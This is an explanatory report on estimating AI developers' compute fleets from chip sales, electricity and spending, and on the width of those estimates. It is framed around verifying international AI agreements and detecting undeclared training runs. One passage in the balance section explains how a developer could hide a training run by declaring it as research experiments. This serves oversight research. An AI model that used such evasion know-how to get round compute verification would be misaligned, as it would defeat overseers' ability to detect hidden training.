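# Error bars when estimating an AI developer's total compute from chips, power and spending

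## What does it mean to estimate a developer's total compute?

An AI developer's total compute is the amount of calculation that all its chips can do, or have done over some period. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, rarely disclose which chips they have, so outsiders estimate the total from indirect evidence such as chip sales, electricity use and spending on rented computers. These estimates have wide error bars. That is a nuisance for someone who only wants to know which company has the most chips, but it matters much more to someone trying to detect a large training run that a developer hasn't disclosed.

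AI chips are processors that do enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations at the same time, which is most of the computing an AI system needs. Nvidia designs the best-known ones, including its two recent generations, Hopper and Blackwell. Google designs TPUs, and Amazon has Trainium. Much of the public evidence on this subject comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on the AI industry. According to its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and a single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Work is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do per second.

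Developers use their chips for training, research experiments and inference. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until it does its task well. Research experiments are trial runs, often small, that show which ideas deserve a full-size training run, and they take a larger share of compute than most people expect. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of models it released. They put the share at about 12% for Z.ai and about 23% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that published their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. These figures exclude inference.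 In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development and half to inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

### The balance

An outsider who compares a developer's total compute with its declared uses could detect undeclared ones. The idea comes mostly from work on how countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides the job into checking that the declared uses of compute are what the developer claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses. One of its proposals is to put sensors such as power meters into data centers, estimate from the readings how much compute the site should have used, and see whether the declared jobs add up to that amount. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and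 Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar procedure called compute accounting. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, a verifier confirms the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

Both schemes need access to the data center or its records. Anyone without access has to rely on evidence available from outside. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list energy monitoring, customs records and financial transactions among the methods a government could use without the other side's consent. They think a reasonably accurate measure of a data center's energy use would give a reasonable approximation of its FLOP, but warn that coarse measurements may catch only large-scale violations.

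How large a violation has to be depends on a simple subtraction:

> residual = estimated total compute − declared uses

Suppose an outsider estimates a developer's total at 100 units and the developer declares uses that add up to 90. The residual is 10 units. A covert agent training run, meaning undeclared training of a model that pursues goals over many steps without human direction, would sit in those 10 units. Unfortunately a lot of other things would sit there too. Written out in full, and assuming that the declared uses are true, the same residual is

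> residual = hidden run + other undeclared jobs + idle capacity + estimation error

The error in the estimate can be larger than any hidden run. If the true total in the example is 93 units, error accounts for 7 of the 10 units in the residual, and a hidden run for at most 3. The estimate can also be too low. If the true total is 110, the developer has 20 undeclared units and the residual shows only half of them. A negative residual means that the estimate is too low or the declaration too high, but it doesn't show whether a hidden run exists.

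The declared uses may be false. A developer could hide a training run by declaring it as research experiments, which already take most of the research budget and so could plausibly include it. The total would still match and the residual would stay at zero, because the subtraction finds only compute that a developer has left out of its declaration. Baker and colleagues therefore need their first check, on the content of declared uses.

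Hardly any declarations of this kind exist. Denain and Wu note that companies rarely disclose how they divide up their compute. Public estimates of the first term of the balance already exist, but for now a law or treaty would have to create most of the second.

### Units

Chips differ a great deal in speed, so a plain count of them means little. The common currency is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, after Nvidia's H100, a chip of 2022. The H100's rated speed is 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a format that uses few digits per number and so runs fast. To convert any other chip, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides its rated 8-bit speed by the H100's:

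> H100e = number of chips × (rated 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ 1,979 trillion per second)

Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is about 0.66 H100e. For a chip that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed.

The H100e unit is based on what a chip can do on paper. Real work also depends on memory and on the links between chips, so actual performance can differ widely from the paper figure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that act over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100e is a fair unit for the maximum number of operations a set of chips could do, but a rougher one for how much a developer can get done with them.

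A second source of confusion is the difference between a stock and a flow. A developer's fleet, meaning all the AI chips it can use on a given date, whether owned or rented, is a stock. The compute it uses over a year is a flow, and the natural unit is the H100-year, which is one H100e available for one year. At rated speed, an H100-year is about 6.2 × 10²² FLOP.

When a fleet grows quickly, its size at the end of the year can be much larger than the compute it supplied over the year. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's fleet at about 384,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate in between, it could have supplied only about 900,000 H100-years over 2025. Even if OpenAI had declared every job it ran that year and no chip had ever stood idle, an outsider who subtracted the declared use from the year-end fleet would find a residual of more than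 800,000, entirely because the fleet is a stock and the use is a flow. A hidden run is also a flow, so one that occupied 100,000 H100e for three months would count as 25,000 H100-years.

### Three routes to the total

Outsiders get to the size of a fleet by counting chips, by converting electricity or by dividing spending by a price. With made-up round numbers, each route is one line of arithmetic:

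> Chips: 400,000 chips × 2.5 H100e per chip = 1,000,000 H100e
>
> Power: 1,000 megawatts × 1,000 H100e per megawatt = 1,000,000 H100e
>
> Spending: $17.5 billion a year ÷ ($2 per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours in a year) ≈ 1,000,000 H100e

The megawatts in the second line are IT power, the electricity that servers and network equipment draw, excluding cooling and other building loads. The dollars in the third line are a run rate, meaning spending at one moment expressed as an amount per year. A bill for the whole year adds up spending over that period, so it needs a further conversion to estimate the fleet on a particular date.

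Nobody outside the company knows the numbers on the left exactly. If the developer in the third line actually pays $2.50 an hour, its fleet is 800,000 H100e and the estimate is 25% too high.

### Intervals and errors

Because the inputs are uncertain, a careful estimator gives a range as well as a central figure. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI gets its intervals by Monte Carlo simulation. It chooses a spread of plausible values for each uncertain input, such as a price. A computer then draws a random value from each spread, calculates the size of the fleet, and repeats this many times. The middle result is the median, and the interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. If the spreads were well chosen, the true fleet will be larger than the top of the range about one time in twenty.

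That condition matters a lot because the spreads come from evidence where it exists and from judgment elsewhere, and Epoch AI admits to "some guesswork". The interval is therefore closer to a statement of belief than to an opinion poll's margin of error, which is calculated from the sample size. It also covers only the mistakes the estimator thought of.

Random errors push some estimates up and others down. For example, OpenAI rounds the power figures it publishes to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, which may add a little in one year and take a little away in the next. Averaging reduces these errors. If ten independent estimates are each typically off by 20%, their average is typically off by about 6%. A bias pushes every estimate the same way, so averaging doesn't reduce it. If every estimate uses the same conversion factor and it is 20% too high, the average will also be 20% too high, however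 many estimates there are.

Epoch AI's corrections show how large a bias can be before anyone notices it. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 volume from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million after it switched from inferences about one group of data centers to Amazon's own disclosures, according to the *Changelog* (2026) for its chip sales data. At 0.66 H100e per chip, the cut removed about 700,000 H100e. A month later, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from a catch-all category of owners. This error had inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5%, according to the *Changelog* (2026) for its chip ownership data.

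Estimators who suspect shared errors can build them into a simulation. Denain and Wu did so for the price of chip time and for model FLOP utilization (the operations a model's mathematics requires, divided by the operations the chips could have done in the same time at their rated speed). They treated both as market-wide conditions, so in each round of the simulation they drew one price and one utilization figure and applied them to every model.

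A constant bias distorts growth rates less than levels. If Epoch AI's conversion from megawatts to chips were 20% too high in both 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's fleet would still have grown about 4.5-fold. The residual is a difference between levels, so the full amount of a 20% error in the total carries over to it.

### The public estimates

The main public example is a set of estimates that Epoch AI released in September 2026 for the five developers that it believes had the most compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the following fleets for December 31, 2025. The last column shows how far the ends of each interval lie from the median.

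| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Ends against the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,740,000 | 1,250,000–2,190,000 | −28% / +26% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,580,000 | 1,010,000–2,550,000 | −36% / +61% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,720,000 | −29% / +45% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,640,000 | −39% / +65% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | −8% / +24% |

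For SpaceXAI the launch post has a slightly different estimate, 615,000 with an interval of 551,000 to 700,000. The table follows the methodology page.

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total for all AI chips operating worldwide at that date at roughly 16 million H100e, assuming chips enter service three months after sale. The intervals are widest for the labs inside Google and Meta, because the parent companies own huge numbers of chips and say little about which of them the labs can use. OpenAI's range is narrower because the company has published its power capacity, but it still spans 940,000 H100e, more than SpaceXAI's entire fleet.

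Which chips count toward a developer's compute is partly a matter of convention. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud service and sells access to them. Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI does not pay for them, but it counts the equivalent chips for Anthropic, which does pay. Epoch AI thinks such choices may change the two developers' figures by 10% to 25%. Anyone computing a residual would have to make sure that the developer's declaration used the same convention. Otherwise, the compute for a whole cloud service could appear in the residual as unexplained.

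The figures are also old for this industry. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Finally, when Epoch AI writes of compute that developers "use", it means compute that is available to them. It does not model utilization, the share of time that available chips are running a job. The table therefore gives the size of each fleet but not how busy it was, which matters for the balance. A developer with a steady fleet of a million H100e that runs jobs 80% of the time uses 800,000 H100-years in a year. Even if it truthfully declares all of that, an outsider with a perfect estimate of the fleet finds a residual of 200,000 H100-years, all of it idle time.

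## How well can a developer's chips be counted?

Chipmakers publish their revenue every quarter but seldom say how many chips they sold, so estimates of a developer's chip count start from revenue. Epoch AI splits a chipmaker's revenue among its chip models and divides each part by that model's average price to get a number of chips. It then works out who bought them, subtracts the chips that haven't been installed yet and, where the buyer is a company like Google, estimates how much of the rest its AI lab can use. The early steps start from published accounts, but the last is mostly judgment and adds the most error.

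### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's accounts are the best starting point. In the nine months to October 2025, its data center division took in $131.4 billion, of which $111.0 billion was for what Nvidia calls compute (chips and the computers around them) and the rest was for networking equipment. Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95% to 99% of compute revenue, with the remainder coming from software and cloud services. An error in that assumption would change the chip count by a few percent at most.

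Splitting the revenue by chip model is harder. Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales this way, but its executives tell investors a good deal. For instance, they said Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025 and nearly 70% of data center compute revenue in the next quarter. The estimators fill in the gaps themselves. They also group similar models together, such as the H100 and the H200 (an H100 with more memory), and treat sales of one lesser chip, the L40, as zero.

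Then comes the price. These are the ranges that Epoch AI uses for the main Nvidia chips:

| Chip | Assumed price |
|---|---|
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20 (a weaker chip for China), 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | $33,000–42,000 |
| GB300 (later Blackwell) | $38,000–49,000 |

Chips are hard to count partly because it is unclear what a price covers. Nvidia sells some chips on their own and some inside complete servers. Most Blackwell chips go into racks of 72, and analysts estimate that a GB200 rack costs $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. Some of that pays for networking, which Nvidia books separately, and some may go to other companies that assemble the racks. After allowing for this, the estimators arrived at $35,000 to $40,000 for a GB200, then widened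 the range at both ends, a step they call "somewhat unprincipled".

If Nvidia earns $10 billion from GB200s, it has sold about 303,000 chips at $33,000 each, or about 238,000 at $42,000. A GB200 is about 2.5 H100e, so the same $10 billion could represent 600,000 to 770,000 H100e.

Splitting sales wrongly between chip models also causes errors, because newer chips give more compute per dollar. At mid-range prices, a billion dollars of Hopper sales in 2025 is about 39,000 H100e, while a billion dollars of GB200 sales is about 68,000. An estimator now has to divide the money among at least three generations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts Nvidia's data center revenue at $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Nearly $20 billion of Nvidia's revenue that quarter came from Rubin, the generation after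 Blackwell, in its first quarter of production shipments. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia was also still selling Hopper, including $2.4 billion worth to China.

### Checking the model against Nvidia's own numbers

Nvidia has given outsiders one good chance to test the method. In October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said how many Hopper and Blackwell chips the company had shipped, excluding China. He gave 4 million chips and $100 billion in revenue for Hopper, and 6 million "GPUs" for Blackwell. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) repeated the Blackwell figure as "6 million Blackwell units", and CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) repeated it as six million Blackwell GPUs.

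A Blackwell chip contains two large pieces of silicon, called dies, and Huang counted each die as a GPU, as small print on his slide explained. His 6 million GPUs were 3 million chips in the usual sense. Converting all 6 million at 2.5 H100e each would overstate the total by about 7.5 million H100e, which is more than the five developers in Epoch AI's table had combined at the end of 2025.

| Shipped through October 2025, excluding China | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia | Difference |
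|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |

The revenue in this model comes straight from Nvidia's accounts, so the 15% gap has to come from the split between generations or from the price. Price alone could explain it. At the middle of the assumed price ranges, 2.54 million Blackwells come to about $100 billion, or $39,000 each. If the same revenue came from 3 million chips, the average price would be about $33,000. Both prices are plausible, since Huang said in 2024 that a B200, the basic Blackwell chip, would cost $30,000 to $40,000, and Epoch AI says that cheaper Blackwell variants may have sold better than it assumed.

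The revenue split between Hopper and Blackwell could also be wrong. If the model assigns some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, it will count too many Hoppers and too few Blackwells, which is the pattern in the table. The model's Hopper revenue is about $126 billion, well above Huang's figure of $100 billion, though he was probably rounding. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's remarks on the split were fairly specific and leaves the discrepancy unresolved.

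The two misses partly cancel when converted to H100e. If a Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100e, the model's total is about 7% below the total implied by Huang's numbers. That's a good result for an estimate built from accounts and press reports, but the Hopper comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug that had made the model use higher chip prices than intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so the estimators raised their price assumptions and got almost the same count as before. Because they adjusted the model to fit Nvidia's disclosure, the disclosure can't independently confirm it. The Blackwell comparison is more informative, and the true gap there may exceed 15%, since the head of a listed company would more likely round a sales figure down than up.

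### Chips that nobody sells on the open market

Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip designer that arranges their manufacture. Google doesn't disclose how many it buys, and there is no market price. Epoch AI therefore starts from Broadcom's revenue from AI chips, about $20 billion in 2025, of which roughly 65% came from chips made for particular customers. It attributes about $12 billion of that to Google. To estimate the price, it adds up what a TPU costs to make and applies Broadcom's estimated profit margin. For the TPUv7 this gives $9,800 to $14,700, with a median of $12,000. One semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000. If that firm is right, the same spending bought 50% more chips than the median price implies.

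Getting the mix of TPU models wrong can cause even larger errors. In January 2026, after consulting experts, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and how quickly Google moves production to a new TPU. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by about 5%, but their estimated combined compute rose by 36%, because it now counted more of them as recent, powerful models.

Across all chipmakers, most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction from the median. They leave out chips that Epoch AI doesn't track, including Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's, and those of startups such as Cerebras, which has signed a major deal with OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks these together are probably less than 10% of the world's AI compute. The undercount could be worst for a developer that relied heavily on one of these chipmakers, since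 the model would miss those chips completely.

### Who bought them

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Chip sales can be traced only as far as the cloud companies that rent to them, so Epoch AI estimates both fleets from electric power. If a lab is part of a company that buys its own chips, sales can be traced to that company.

The largest buyers are Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, which the industry calls hyperscalers. Nvidia said for most of 2025 that large cloud providers accounted for about half of its data center revenue. Nvidia doesn't disclose how much each one bought, so Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates of their shares, which for 2024 were about 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta and 8% each for Amazon and Google. It then adjusts the shares for 2025. It raises Meta's to about 13% because an 11% share would mean that Meta spent a smaller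 fraction of its capital spending on Nvidia in a year when AI was driving that spending up.

A dollar share isn't quite a share of chips, because big buyers get discounts. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of

> (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With *h* at 50% and a discount of 5% to 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06, so the discount matters much less than the analysts' shares. Most of those shares date from 2024 or early 2025.

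Nvidia's filings report the revenue shares of its biggest direct customers without naming them. In the quarter to October 2026, three of them accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of revenue. These shares are of limited use for counting a developer's chips, partly because, as Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026) notes, a direct customer may be a server builder that passes the chips on. The part of the market that is harder to trace is also growing faster. Tom's Hardware reports that hyperscalers spent 71% more on Nvidia's data center products than a year earlier, while all other customers together spent 195% more.

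### Chips still in boxes

A chipmaker books revenue when it delivers a chip, often to a company that builds servers. Someone still has to assemble the server, ship it and install it in a building with enough power. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it was installing chips within weeks. Epoch AI says detailed evidence on deployment lags is lacking, and it assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with one quarter as the central value.

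A three-month lag between the sale of a chip and its use matters because fleets grow quickly. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and a fleet that triples every year was 76% of its present size three months ago and 58% six months ago. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI counts 16 million of these as running at that date, assuming a lag of one quarter. A lag of two quarters would leave about 12 million, a difference of more than twice OpenAI's whole fleet.

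Some delays affect all owners at once. In early 2025, racks of GB200s overheated, and cloud companies that had already received them had to wait months to use them. During such a delay, an estimator who assumes the usual lag between delivery and use would overstate how many working chips every owner has.

Using a single lag for all chips causes an error in the other direction. Suppose an owner's total purchases have grown from 100 chips to 300 in a year, and two-thirds of its chips sit in storage for twelve months while the rest go straight into service. It has about 167 chips running, but an estimator who applied the typical twelve-month lag to every chip would estimate 100.

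### How much does the lab get?

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs were among the widest in Epoch AI's table. The figures below are for each step of the estimate, to show where the width comes from. They are for the end of 2025, in H100e or percent, and each "spread" column is the top of the 90% interval divided by the bottom.

| Step | Google DeepMind | Spread | Meta Superintelligence Labs | Spread |
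|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips the parent owns | 4.98M (4.25M–5.85M) | 1.4 | 2.31M (1.87M–2.84M) | 1.5 |
| Share in operation | 69% (55%–88%) | 1.6 | 74% (62%–91%) | 1.5 |
| Chips in operation | 3.42M (2.62M–4.55M) | 1.7 | 1.72M (1.31M–2.29M) | 1.7 |
| Lab's share of those | 46% (32%–67%) | 2.1 | 52% (33%–81%) | 2.5 |
| Chips rented from others | none modeled | | 91,000 (0–279,000) | |
| Lab's fleet | 1.58M (1.01M–2.55M) | 2.5 | 996,000 (606,000–1.64M) | 2.7 |

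If someone counted every working chip at Google and found exactly 3.42 million H100e, DeepMind's share could still be between 32% and 67%, so its fleet would be between about 1.1 million and 2.3 million H100e. That is only a little better than the published interval. If Google instead announced that DeepMind's share was exactly 46%, and the chip count stayed as uncertain as it is now, the interval would shrink to about 1.2 million to 2.1 million.

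The best evidence on DeepMind's share is a remark by Alphabet's chief financial officer that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's part of each half separately:

> 0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46%

The 35% is for the cloud half, where businesses pay to use DeepMind's Gemini models and other customers, including Anthropic, rent chips. The 57% is for the internal half, which covers DeepMind's research and consumer Gemini but also search, advertising, maps and everything else Google does with AI. The 50% is less solid than it looks, because nobody outside Alphabet knows whether the company measured it in dollars, megawatts or calculations.

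The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of all Google's compute went to DeepMind's training, presumably including research. With the compute for consumer Gemini added, DeepMind could easily use the entire half that Google keeps for itself, leaving nothing for search and advertising. Either that estimate is too high or the even split with Google Cloud is only rough. For 2024, when Google gave no split, the model uses a range of 25% to 75% for DeepMind's share, which Epoch AI calls "a fairly unprincipled guess". The resulting estimate is a fleet of 420,000 H100e, with an interval from 214,000 to 775,000.

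Meta's AI lab shares chips with the systems that pick posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Analysts suggested in mid-2025, in passing on a podcast, that such systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's chips. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute that Meta added that year to the lab. Meta said early in 2025 that most of its capital spending would go to its core business and not to generative AI. The lab could still get more than half of the AI spending, because the core business also includes spending unrelated to AI. For example, if 70% of Meta's capital spending went to AI, the core business could reach 51% of the total with the 30% unrelated to AI and only 21% for recommendation systems. The lab would then get the remaining 49%, which is about 70% of the AI spending.

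An outsider looking for a hidden run could avoid the question by treating all of Google as the developer, because Google can move chips from advertising to DeepMind at any time. The interval would be narrower as a fraction of the total but wider in absolute terms, at 1.9 million H100e instead of 1.5 million. Google would also have to declare what it does with every chip in search, advertising and the cloud, including the ones its customers rent.

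### SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI's interval, 587,000 to 787,000 H100e, is much narrower, mostly because its chips are at two known sites near Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips by the end of 2025, or about 276,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 GB200s, or about 278,000 H100e. Epoch AI takes the chip counts from company statements, and also uses satellite images and the filings of SpaceX, which owns the sites and is now a listed company.

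About 554,000 H100e are close to certain. The remaining doubt is about when the second phase of Colossus 2, with another 278,000 H100e, came online. It was online by April 2026, and the model assigns a one-in-three chance that some of it was already running on December 31, so the interval extends further above the median than below it. Smaller sites and rented chips add about 61,000 H100e, with a range of 30,000 to 122,000.

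CoreWeave's disclosures allow a narrow estimate of its chips. The company published its total number of chips for the end of 2024 and its power capacity for every quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimates its working fleet at the end of 2025 at 758,000 to 805,000 H100e, about 3% either side of the median.

SpaceXAI's compute has since become harder to estimate. For 2025, outsiders could reasonably assume that the lab used everything at Colossus. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, and it has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October. The two sites held about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, of which perhaps 1.1 million were left for SpaceXAI. Outsiders can still count the chips, but they increasingly have to estimate the lab's share too, as they do for DeepMind.

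### Whose chips are they when a cloud company runs the model?

When cloud companies sell a developer's model themselves, Epoch AI has to estimate how many chips they use to run it. It counts these chips for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of such sales. Epoch AI thinks the partners keep 20% to 40% of the revenue, which puts total sales at roughly $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of what customers paid to use Anthropic's models. Most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training, so serving these customers used only about 10% of its compute, or about 120,000 H100e.

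OpenAI didn't pay for Microsoft's chips, so there is no bill from which to estimate their number. In May 2026 Epoch AI thought including them would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, with 50% as an upper bound. By September it was treating 25% as the high estimate, which would still be about 435,000 H100e.

For detecting hidden training, control of the chips matters more than who pays for them. A developer may be unable to move chips from a cloud company's service to its own research. If so, the Microsoft chips don't belong in OpenAI's total, and Anthropic's total is about 10% too high for this purpose, even though Anthropic pays for the chips.

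### Chips missing from the records

Smuggling can make sales records badly wrong. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by sending chips through companies in other countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that a median of 660,000 H100e had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute.

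The report estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first adds up the cases in indictments and news investigations, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100e, and then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators have found between 10% and 80% of the total, with a median of 25%, based partly on a comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This assumption is the weakest part of the method, because a detection rate of 80% means multiplying the known cases by 1.25, while a rate of 10% means multiplying them by ten. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, and gives a median of 700,000 H100e.

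Other groups have made similar estimates. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, looked at 2024 alone, and CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives their range as 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work through 2025. Converted to H100e, the estimates compare like this:

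| Estimate | Period | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The rough agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI's resale calculation borrows much of its method from CNAS, including the number of chips per seller. If CNAS misjudged the sellers, all of these estimates would be off.

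Nvidia's revenue includes sales of smuggled chips, but the records show the wrong owner. Epoch AI found that the known cases ran through middlemen, and its ownership estimates assume that no smuggled chips came from the purchases of hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. On that assumption, smuggling has little effect on the estimates for Google or Meta. It could change the estimate for a Chinese developer greatly, and any other developer that wanted to hide its purchases could also buy through middlemen.

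Even a physical count may not settle where a company's chips went. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's check of Megaspeed's sites found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, and Epoch AI's model still includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

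## How well does electric power reveal the number of chips?

Every working chip needs electricity, whoever owns it and whatever the sales records say. If an outsider knows how much power a data center can supply, three steps lead to its compute:

> IT power = facility power ÷ PUE
>
> Chips = IT power ÷ watts per installed chip
>
> H100e = chips × H100e per chip

Facility power is the total power a site can draw, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power, so at a PUE of 1.2 those extras add 20% to what the servers and network equipment need. Watts per installed chip include the chip's own power and its share of the power for the server, network and supporting computers.

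In the *Methodology* for its data center database, Epoch AI uses a default power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. In its estimates for individual developers, it puts an installed H100 at about 1,453 watts and an installed GB200 at about 2,090 watts.

| 100 MW site | PUE 1.2 | PUE 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 83 MW | 71 MW |
| If every chip is an H100 | 57,000 chips, or 57,000 H100e | 49,000 chips, or 49,000 H100e |
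| If every chip is a GB200 | 40,000 chips, or 101,000 H100e | 34,000 chips, or 86,000 H100e |

A supply of 100 MW could power between 49,000 and 101,000 H100e. The estimate varies by 76% with the choice of chip and by 17% with the PUE.

### How much power does a chip need?

Most estimates start from the manufacturer's rating, which is the most power the equipment should ever draw. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW, or 1,275 watts per chip. The chip accounts for 700 of those watts, and the rest goes to ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards.

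Real servers draw less than that. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered one of these servers at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York while it trained different models:

| Job | Median draw | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | 18% |
| Training an image classifier, small batches | 4.68 kW | 46% |
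| Training an image classifier, large batches | 6.26 kW | 61% |
| Training a language model | 7.92 kW | 78% |
| Stress test of all processors | 8.43 kW | 83% |

A single server never drew more than 8.48 kW, even in a test designed to push every processor to its limit. One server may not represent a large cluster, where chips also spend time waiting for data from each other. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) therefore added public benchmark data from training runs across many servers. Demanding jobs drew on average no more than 76% of rated power. Estimates based on rated power missed the actual draw by 27% to 37%, compared with about 11% for a model based on the number of operations each server performed.

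Those measurements were taken during training. An idle H100 draws 72.5 watts, about a tenth of its rating, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026).

Whether the gap between rated and actual power affects a chip count depends on how the operator filled the building. An operator who allots each server its rated power leaves a lot of power unused. The Brookhaven racks held five servers each, and Latif and colleagues concluded that their power supply could support a sixth without reducing the safety margin. If the operator added that server, an outsider who assumed rated power would miss it, and the racks would hold 20% more chips than estimated.

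Meta does something similar on a much larger scale. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes how the company planned a 150 MW site for GB200s. The chip can draw up to 1,200 watts, but Meta's simulations showed that cutting the limit to 1,000 watts would reduce its speed by only 5% in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. Power was the scarce resource, so it made sense to run more chips at a lower limit. Meta calculated that the site could support 74,000 GB200s at 1,200 watts or 86,000 at 960 watts. It installed about 83,000, and later raised the limit to 1,020 watts after measuring how much power the racks used.

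One of Meta's racks of 36 chips would need 72.1 kW, or about 2,000 watts per chip, with every component at full draw. Meta planned for only 49.2 kW, or about 1,370 watts per chip, partly because the components rarely peak at the same time.

Published power ratings for newer racks differ. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) uses 120 kW for a rack of 72 GB200s, 135 kW for the later GB300 and a third-party figure of 220 kW for Rubin. Epoch AI's server figures imply 132 kW for the GB200 rack, which is 10% higher, and 140 kW for the GB300 rack. Going by the paper's ratings, an estimator who applied the GB200's wattage to a site full of Rubin chips would overcount them by more than 80%.

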